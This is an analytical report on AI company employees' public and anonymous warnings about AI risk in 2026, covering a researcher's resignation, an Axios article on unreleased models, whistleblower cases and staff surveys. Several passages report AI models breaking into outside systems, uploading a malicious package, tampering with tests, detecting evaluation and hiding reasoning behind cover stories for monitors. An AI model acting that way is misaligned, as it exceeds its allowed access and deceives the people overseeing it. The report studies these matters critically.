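On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He also claimed to be reporting what the people who build AI believe, and within days several of them publicly agreed with at least part of what he wrote.

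### Who Coxon was

Coxon was 27, British, and had studied mathematics. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. He had spent about three years at the two companies, the last four months of them at Anthropic. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found the company's efforts sincere, but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

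Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company was reportedly preparing to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Daniel Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI, while Coxon gave up equity that had not yet vested. That was still a real financial loss, and it removed one obvious motive for exaggerating. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

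Coxon told The New York Times, in a report that The Irish Times republished, that his decision to leave "was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face had made him more worried that companies could not control what they were building. He also told Axios that models now recognise when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

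Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked only for tools that would let the world slow AI development later. He sounded much more alarmed in September than that signature suggested. His view may have hardened over the summer, or he may already have held the stronger view and signed the letter that was available. Signing a mild letter shows only the minimum level of a person's worry, and some signers were blunter at the time. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

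### What he wrote, and what he did not allege

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates the thread into Turkish, and English-language reports quote most of it. Coxon warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building them "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers spoke moderately to the press but expressed fear in private.

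He then tried to explain why such people would keep going. Staff at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they expected no rival to behave as responsibly. Coxon thought this was an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to limit their pace, and thought the Hugging Face break-in had made this easier. He thought avoiding a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should carry on with their work or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

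In interviews over the next two days, Coxon was much gentler about Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not think it was cutting corners on safety. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected growing pressure to do so. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead.

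This is hard to reconcile with his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly", unless he meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. People outside Anthropic could reach or reject that judgement about strategy from public information. His inside knowledge matters more for the claim about what his colleagues say in private.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News disagreed because Coxon was "not revealing non-public information about their practices". Krietzberg is mostly right. The post was a public resignation and an act of dissent, and the only thing it arguably disclosed was the private fears of senior staff. Another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that fear without specifics would lead to bad policy. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026)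 quotes both journalists. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails, or an example of leaders ignoring a warning, but she allowed that a post without such details might make it easier for others to speak, since they would not have to prove a case either.

Forlini also complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. This criticism is less fair, because Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban in the thread. He also suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to AI systems that improve themselves, with international agreements to follow.

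Companies were already releasing some of the specifics that critics wanted. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Anthropic published a longer assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had first said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims", and described some of the models' behaviour as reckless, but thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. Outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's control of its models from the assessment than from Coxon's thread, though it covers past accidents and he was mainly worried about future systems.

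### Statements before and after the post

Several colleagues replied to Coxon directly, and others made statements later in the week. But some of that month's best-known warnings came earlier, so they cannot have been reactions to him.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or 7 September (reports differ) | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | The world is unprepared for a rapid rise in AI; companies should be ready to slow down |
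| 8 September | Jacob Coxon | Resigns from Anthropic |
| 8–9 September | Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | "Jacob is correct here"; the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent |
| 8–9 September | Samuel Marks, head of a research team at Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction |
| By 10 September | Joe Benton, safety researcher at Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" |
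| The same week | Julie Steele, safety researcher at OpenAI | AI companies need to "slow down" |
| 10 September | Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind | AI is advancing fast, and companies should be more open about the risks |
| 11 September | Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind | He is "worried that AI will kill us all" |

Hubinger, Marks and Benton were plainly responding to Coxon. The other statements are less clearly connected to his resignation. Bloomberg reported on the two former researchers without naming them or saying whether his resignation had prompted them to speak. The New York Times presented Steele and Kirsch as following his example, but dated Steele's remark only to that week.

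Hubinger's reply was probably the most important, because he still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for part of the problem he described. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Hubinger added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find such a plan. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that researchers had nothing better than "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

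But Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". He confirmed that he and his colleagues were afraid, but did not endorse the charge that their employer was acting irresponsibly. His estimate also covers the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon wrote about the end of the decade. It would therefore be misleading to say that Anthropic's staff had confirmed Coxon's warning, except about the danger itself.

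### Did he speak for many?

Coxon's statement that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" is too vague to check as a claim about how common that belief is. He didn't say how many of those people he meant, or how likely they thought the outcome was. If half of a company's researchers put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and the other half put it at 30 per cent, they would all believe that AI could kill us all, but they would disagree about almost every practical decision.

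The claim is quite plausible on its weakest reading. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad. The respondents were not a sample of staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, but their answers show that the belief was common among specialists well before 2026. A stronger claim, such as that most employees expect a catastrophe by 2030, would need much better evidence than a few posts on X.

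The three current colleagues who backed Coxon, out of more than 5,000 people at Anthropic, were all safety researchers. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has an unusually good reason to take such a job, so their worry is unsurprising. Coxon's worry is more informative because he worked on making models more powerful.

In his reply, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Marks made a more specific claim: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, outsiders cannot dismiss the fear as something junior staff pick up from one another online. But senior people at Anthropic may worry more because they know more, or because the company's earliest recruits joined out of worry about AI. Marks's remark does not show which explanation is correct, and he gave no figures.

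The best evidence that Coxon's opinions were familiar inside the company comes from private messages. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat after the resignation. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* says that The New York Times saw the chat itself, so the quotations don't depend on memory. The employees were also writing to one another, so they were less likely to be performing for an audience.

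Still, "we" most naturally means the people in that chat. The reporters do not say how many people were in it, how they joined, or how many read the messages without replying. A chat where colleagues regularly discuss the dangers of AI would attract people who want to discuss them.

Isaac and Conger also relied on a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, who described colleagues organising around the risks of AI in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Two said people joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed.

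The article doesn't explain how the reporters found the twelve or how many others they approached. Journalists usually start with people they know and ask for introductions. Employees who are already organising are easy to find this way and have a reason to talk. An engineer who thought Coxon was exaggerating would be less likely to attend the dinners or get a call about them. The twelve can establish that the meetings happened and that some staff were pressing executives for a pause, but not that most staff wanted one.

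The September statements were also not independent of each other. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". He saw the posts as "a bit of a dam break". If so, each person who spoke made it easier for the next, as in threshold models of cascades. In that case, the fear may have been widespread all along, but a dozen linked statements are weaker evidence of that than a dozen independent ones would have been.

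### Reasons to stay and keep building

Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Marks wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less careful rivals.

Executives at both companies were more optimistic. According to Nolan, they said that more powerful models mostly seem better at following users' intentions, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. They also hoped that such models would work out how to make their successors safe, an argument Pachocki had made in the same post in which he favoured slowing down. The strength of that argument depends largely on whether researchers could trust a model's safety research without already knowing how to check the model.

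Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. It pointed to its research into how models reach their decisions, and argued that competing companies needed legally enforceable ways to coordinate. Coxon also wanted coordination, but he disagreed with the company mainly about whether it should keep racing before any was in place.

### The charge of marketing

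Critics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous, since a system that could end humanity sounds powerful. The Associated Press mentioned this suspicion in its report on the resignation, and Axios repeated the claim that the companies were trying to raise their valuations.

Coxon wrote in his thread that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". He gave up unvested equity just before Anthropic expected to list its shares, which supports his claim. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence would also have been a strange thing to tell prospective investors. Axios answered the critics with its own reporting. Its journalists had talked with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". Those people had seen models that the public had not, although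 Axios conceded that nobody outside could verify such vague warnings.

The companies may still benefit from these warnings, since an employee can sincerely fear a technology while her employer gains from the impression that it is powerful. The charge that these warnings are marketing is therefore more plausible as a criticism of how companies use them than as an explanation of why Coxon resigned, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

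### What executives did next

In a staff meeting that week, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside rival companies. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Most of these developments had begun before Coxon resigned, so they can't simply be read as a victory for him. Altman told staff that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had common safety standards, but Pachocki had expressed the same hope, in almost the same words, before the resignation. In July, Altman had also spoken of discussing the "need" to pace AI with White House officials, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training over safety concerns. Amodei had signed the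 July letter, and in June his company had called for a coordinated way to pause.

The resignation may have affected when Amodei published his essay. The essay came out four days after a member of his staff had accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and while employees were pressing executives for a pause. However, an essay of that length may well have been in preparation already.

Neither company stopped. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Two people told The New York Times that companies also feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. This is a real obstacle that only governments can remove.

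### Why this resignation spread so far

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and made nearly the same argument. Mrinank Sharma, who quit Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about a million views in 48 hours.

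The audience had changed a good deal. The Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example of AI acting outside human control, and many Americans had turned against the industry for other reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as readily as a false one, so the number of views does not indicate whether Coxon was right or how many colleagues agreed with him.

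Politicians still responded to the warnings. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said Congress should create an agency to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warnings while promoting a ban on superintelligence, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had already proposed one. The Trump administration had just persuaded the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, to back light regulation of AI, and Trump continued to stress the need to beat China.

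### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

On Thursday 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, it grew out of an informal side project. Its founders wanted better safeguards and a way for employees to collectively hold a company to its safety promises. Two days is very little time to set up an organisation, so they had probably begun before Coxon resigned and used the attention he had attracted.

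Mishkin acknowledged that AI workers might be asking whether they should leave too, but encouraged those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Hirschman described this as a choice between exit and voice. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and probably had little influence there to lose. A senior researcher who resigned might attract as much attention, but would give up more influence over the company's internal debates. A coalition could let such a person stay and bargain alongside colleagues, if enough of them were willing to act when a company broke a promise.

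## Anonymous accounts given to journalists

Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who backed him gave their names, so readers could look up their jobs and judge what they were in a position to know. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article based mainly on anonymous sources. Mills reported that the two companies' internal models were becoming so powerful that "many employees no longer believe they can be safely released", and attributed this to more than two dozen sources.

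### How reporters use unnamed sources

Reporters usually know who their anonymous sources are. Those who cover a company build a list of its current and former employees. They write to employees who have signed petitions or published research, approach people who have just resigned, and ask each source who else they should call. Other sources contact them first. To check that a stranger is an employee, a reporter might ask to see a staff badge or a payslip, or find a mutual acquaintance who can vouch for the person.

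A genuine employee can still be wrong, so the reporter also asks how the source knows, and looks for a document or a second person who independently saw the same thing. Two engineers who heard about a failed test from the same colleague count as one source. Before publishing, the reporter normally asks the company to respond, and an editor may want to know who the sources are.

Reporter and source also agree on how the article will describe the source. "A researcher on OpenAI's alignment team" would tell readers a lot, but the company could interview everyone who fits that description. "A person familiar with the matter" could be an employee, a former employee, an investor or a government official, so readers can't guess at the person's motives. For example, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) quoted a source close to the Trump administration who thought outspoken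 researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and cited a White House official who called the company an incredible partner. The two may have been on opposite sides of an argument inside the government, or the first may not have worked there at all.

Mills describes her sources as "familiar with the internal debates" and at one point as people "inside and outside those companies". So some of them worked for neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, but readers can't tell how many. Readers also can't tell how the rest were divided between the two companies, how many were safety researchers, or whether several came from one team. Even if all of them were current employees, they would be a tiny fraction of the two workforces.

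### What each claim rests on

The article contains at least eight separate claims, and Mills does not attribute them all to the same people.

| Claim | Who makes it | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many employees no longer think it is safe to release the internal models | More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates | None that shows how many |
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | "Sources" | Mathematical proofs produced with such models |
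| The models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests | "The sources" | The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false account of it | "Researchers" and "sources" | None given for these models |
| People are debating whether to keep future models internal, or to train new ones at all | Sources inside and outside the companies | OpenAI's chief scientist publicly proposed limits |
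| Models smarter than people will be able to trick them | One researcher, in a direct quotation | A prediction, so none yet |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what release would mean | A fear about future decisions |
| Executives are out of touch with the severity of the risks | "Multiple" employees of frontier AI companies | An opinion |

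The best supported of these claims is that the powerful models exist. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. He produced the proof with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified it.

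But a company may hold back a model for reasons other than danger. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which it found noticeably better at many internal tasks. The company said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release.

The claims about control are harder to judge. "Difficult, if not impossible" could describe a model that once got around a restriction or one that gets around every restriction. Mills explains why control might become harder as models improve. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for passing tests. A model rewarded for code that passes a test might learn to tamper with the test. Researchers have tried to catch this by having models write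 out their reasoning, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One tester with the records could establish that this happened, but readers can't tell how often it did without the records or the name of a model.

The quoted researcher said that if companies keep making models smarter until they are smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills writes that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

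Mills writes that "multiple" employees at "frontier AI companies" complained that executives were out of touch. That could mean three people or twenty, and some may have worked for Google or Meta. They can reliably report what they think of their bosses, but an engineer may not know what executives have read about the risks or discussed with the board.

The claim about "many employees" is about prevalence but gives no number. More than two dozen sources are better than one, because Mills could compare what people in different jobs had heard. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relied on a single unnamed person for a description of "real concern internally right now from researchers". But each of Mills' sources could speak only for themselves and the colleagues they talked to, and people who worry about a model probably talk most to others who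 worry about it.

The claim also doesn't specify how long the models would be unsafe to release. An employee might mean this month, until researchers solve the control problem, or permanently. Axios used two headlines for the article. In one, employees fear that the models are "too unsafe to release", and in the other the models are "too powerful to ever release". The second doesn't fit all of Mills's reporting, because some insiders told her the problem was fixable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

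### What the companies and their staff replied

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In their published replies, neither company confirmed or disputed that many employees think the models are unsafe.

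Anthropic did challenge one of the proposed solutions. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson said. Anthropic's staff already used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so an unreleased model could still do damage from inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also come from an internal test.

Shortly before the article, on 18 November, OpenAI described pauses in its internal training and its decision to delay a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety criteria. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI also described Control Room, a system for watching the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stopping dangerous ones. OpenAI was still releasing models other than the ones under debate. Exame points out that it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on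 17 November and began offering a version of Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article has no response from executives to the specific charge that they would put profits first. Anthropic's promise to hold back even at a cost is close to a response, but it doesn't commit the company to anything in particular.

No employee of either company is known to have contradicted Mills's article under their own name. This is weak evidence that they agreed with it, because an engineer who thought the internal models were well under control would have to discuss confidential tests to explain why. The closest thing to a staff rebuttal comes from the insiders in the article who believe researchers can fix the problem.

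Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) dismissed the insiders' warnings as "AI FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Sceptics have reason to want more evidence, since the models are secret and outsiders cannot test them.

### How other outlets changed the claim

Other news sites retold the article the same day, and several changed its account of who believed what. In Sweden, Omni's *Källor på Anthropic och Open AI* described the more than two dozen sources as about twenty employees, which lowered the number and left out the sources who weren't employees. In Exame's headline, employees stated flatly that new models were already too powerful to release, although the article itself was among the most careful. Business Today's headline, *'Stop training new models'*, gave the most drastic position, which a reader could easily take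 for the general view.

Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) described the employees' fear as terror. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* said in its headline that worry about executives "spreads", but Mills had no earlier count to show that it was spreading. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reported a divide between researchers and executives over whether to continue, whereas Mills had described debates within the companies without putting all the researchers on one side and all the executives on the other.

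Some versions were milder than the original. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* described many employees as only "questioning" whether the technology had become too powerful. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) reported that "some" employees believed companies should never release the models, wording that the evidence supports better than "many".

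Politicians went further than most of the press. IBTimes UK reports that Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, argued against waiting until the next year to act, saying the alarm was nearly universal. He may have meant experts in general, but accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people can't show that alarm was nearly universal among the staff of two companies. These retellings brought the accounts to more readers, but they all relied on Mills's interviews and added no evidence.

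### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

An anonymous account is easier to judge once documents or later events have confirmed part of it. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, published in April 2026, includes several such accounts among its sixteen anonymous cases. Six of the sixteen cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI.

Those two companies therefore make up more than two-thirds of the anonymous cases, but this doesn't show that they behave worse than the others. Reporters may follow them more closely, or their staff may be more willing to talk. AIWI also chose which cases to include.

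In August 2025, a leaked 200-page document from Meta showed that the company's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to AIWI, Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the document. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. An employee describing the rule from memory might have misunderstood or exaggerated it, but investigators had the wording itself and did not need to know who had leaked it or why.

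A second disclosure came in early 2026, when anonymous sources said that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop the limits on military use from a $200 million contract, and that a senior official had threatened to call the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that by early March the department had applied that label and was cutting its use of Claude. This confirmed the demand and the threat, but not the claim that Anthropic's engineers were worried. The details of the dispute could have come from the Pentagon as easily as from Anthropic.

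Both confirmed disclosures were claims that something existed. A leaked document could not similarly confirm that "many employees" think a model is unsafe, unless it was a staff survey.

AIWI found that all six named cases led to some change at the company, but an employee can't use this to estimate her own chance of success, because AIWI published only 22 of the more than 70 cases it reviewed. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 70 involved named people and that only the six published ones led to any change. The success rate among named cases would then be 20 per cent, but a reader of the collection would see 100 per cent. Counting people whose complaints changed nothing and never reached a newspaper would lower the rate further, and AIWI had no way of finding most of them.

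AIWI also counts very different actions as change. Microsoft updated some safety features, while Google abandoned Dragonfly. Even where a company changed course, the whistleblower may have had little to do with it. AIWI describes Daniel Kokotajlo's direct influence on later laws, for example, as unknown.

AIWI also argues that anonymous reporting is now "far outpacing public disclosure". It counts sixteen anonymous cases from a single year and six named ones dating back to 2018. But it collected anonymous cases only for that year, so it has no earlier figure to compare them with. It also left out some people who spoke publicly in that period, such as Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026.

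The descriptions of sources in the collection vary a good deal. One story about xAI came from more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for the company's chatbot, Grok. They reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Readers know much less about Mills's sources than about these workers, who are also unnamed but whose job explains why they would have come across such material.

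### When a company looks for the source

A reporter can keep a source's name secret, but the published story may still contain clues to the source's identity. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how the leak-tracing system in AIWI's collection is said to work. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, emails and Slack messages. ChatGPT then finds the files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

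A list of the employees who could open a leaked document doesn't prove that any of them leaked it. The company learns little from a list of 400 names, but it can question everyone on a list of six. An innocent employee may come under suspicion just for having read the document.

Palazzolo's report for The Information, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, relies on one anonymous source. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the custom ChatGPT.

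OpenAI has given a broader reason for investigating its own staff. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* quotes a job advertisement for someone to "detect, analyze, and mitigate potential insider threats". Those threats could include a spy stealing a model for a foreign government, and most of the company's critics would also want that spy caught. But access records look much the same whether an employee sold a document to a rival or showed it to a reporter because she thought it revealed a danger.

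OpenAI has also fired staff over alleged disclosures to people other than journalists. News broke on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over allegations that they had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. They denied mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI's statements about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their view that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety.

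OpenAI said that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It had already told Axios that keeping its systems safe required a "deep level of trust". Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Either way, any OpenAI employees who spoke to Mills that autumn had a recent reason to withhold their names, and little legal protection if the company identified them.

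That may also be why her article has so few details. The name of a model, the date of a test or a description of what went wrong would have helped readers judge the claims, but could also have narrowed down who her sources were. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". They would have to give up their anonymity to testify at a public hearing. A congressional committee could instead question them in private and ask to see the test records, but the public would then have to trust the committee's account, as it now has to trust Axios's.

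## Surveys and interviews of AI company staff

Reporters mostly hear from employees who are willing to talk to them. A survey could also reach employees who aren't, perhaps because they are afraid or because they think their worried colleagues are wrong. Few people have tried to ask many AI company employees the same questions, and the largest published attempts asked staff about their company's models rather than about the company.

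### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

AIWI, working with Coventry University, developed the survey most relevant to dissent. The university's ethics board approved the questions, and AIWI opened the survey to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover the concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and which channels they can use. Employees can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, so employees cannot help or hurt their employer by answering.

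AIWI has promised a report, but neither the results nor the number of respondents is publicly known. AIWI's survey is separate from the 34-question survey that the Future of Life Institute used to compare whistleblowing policies, which the companies filled in themselves.

AIWI has to verify that respondents are real employees without learning who they are. It could check most reliably by sending each employee a personal link at their work email address, but the employer might see the email, and anyone who obtained the records could match answers to names. An open link is safer for employees, but an outsider, such as an activist, could fill in the survey many times.

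AIWI relies on indirect checks. It recruits in ways that give it some idea of where respondents come from, asks trivial questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory answers afterwards. These checks would probably catch the teenager, but would be less likely to catch a recent ex-employee or an outsider with a friend at the company. Questions about one company's office life are also hard to use with respondents who decline to name their company.

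The checks are in tension with AIWI's privacy promises. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but says further down the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The first may refer to IP addresses and the second to something like completion times, but a nervous employee who read the details would still notice the discrepancy.

The organisers of the February 2026 letter on military use verified every signer, so even people who signed anonymously had to trust the organisers with their names. AIWI asks its respondents for less trust, but as a result it is less sure who answered.

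Anonymity is probably worth its drawbacks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends anonymous surveys as one remedy for self-censorship, since staff may hold back from outside reviewers if they worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or stand to gain from a model's release. But anonymity doesn't prevent self-selection. People who spend 15 minutes on a whistleblowing group's survey have probably already thought about speaking up. Their answers could help identify the kinds of obstacles employees face, but would be much less useful for estimating how common those obstacles are.

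### Two sets of interviews

The US State Department commissioned a report on the national-security risks of AI from Gladstone AI, which published it in March 2024. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, writes that Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, but does not say how many were employees. The report includes some of the employees' concerns without naming the person or the company.

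One employee described a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests. Each claim is about a problem at a single lab, but readers don't know which one, so nobody outside could check it.

The report also said that security at many leading labs could not withstand a sustained attempt at theft by a sophisticated attacker, "by the private judgment of many of their own technical staff". Mills's article on unreleased models, published more than two and a half years later, also relied on the word "many" to indicate prevalence. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project to Perrigo as having become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would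 avoid catastrophe, so researchers without those doubts had no reason to use it.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is more recent and describes its sample much more clearly. It is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, a response rate of 14 per cent. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at them, and most of the rest were academics. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two earlier interview studies on similar subjects had only eight and five participants.

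Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants through papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Most participants therefore already had some interest in the subject. The researchers asked them, among other things, whether they saw the automation of AI research as a significant risk, and why.

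According to the study's abstract, 20 of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a chart in the same study and reports that 14 of 25 considered it a serious or primary risk. The difference may come from how the researchers categorised the interviews. The first author sorted the themes alone, while Claude sorted the anonymised transcripts into the categories used in the charts. One participant said that automated research "just speeds up other threat models". A person or a model had to decide whether that counted as calling it one of the most urgent risks, whereas a fixed question with a list of answers would have left that decision to the participant.

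Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues also found that everyone they interviewed at the companies reported regular internal discussion of the subject. One said that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and encourage staff to think about them. Another thought that academics who raised such questions risked losing funding. This is evidence that AI companies don't silence all talk of danger, though it comes from seven people who were comfortable enough to give an interview. Employees may also find it easier to discuss a danger to the world than to say their own company is handling it badly.

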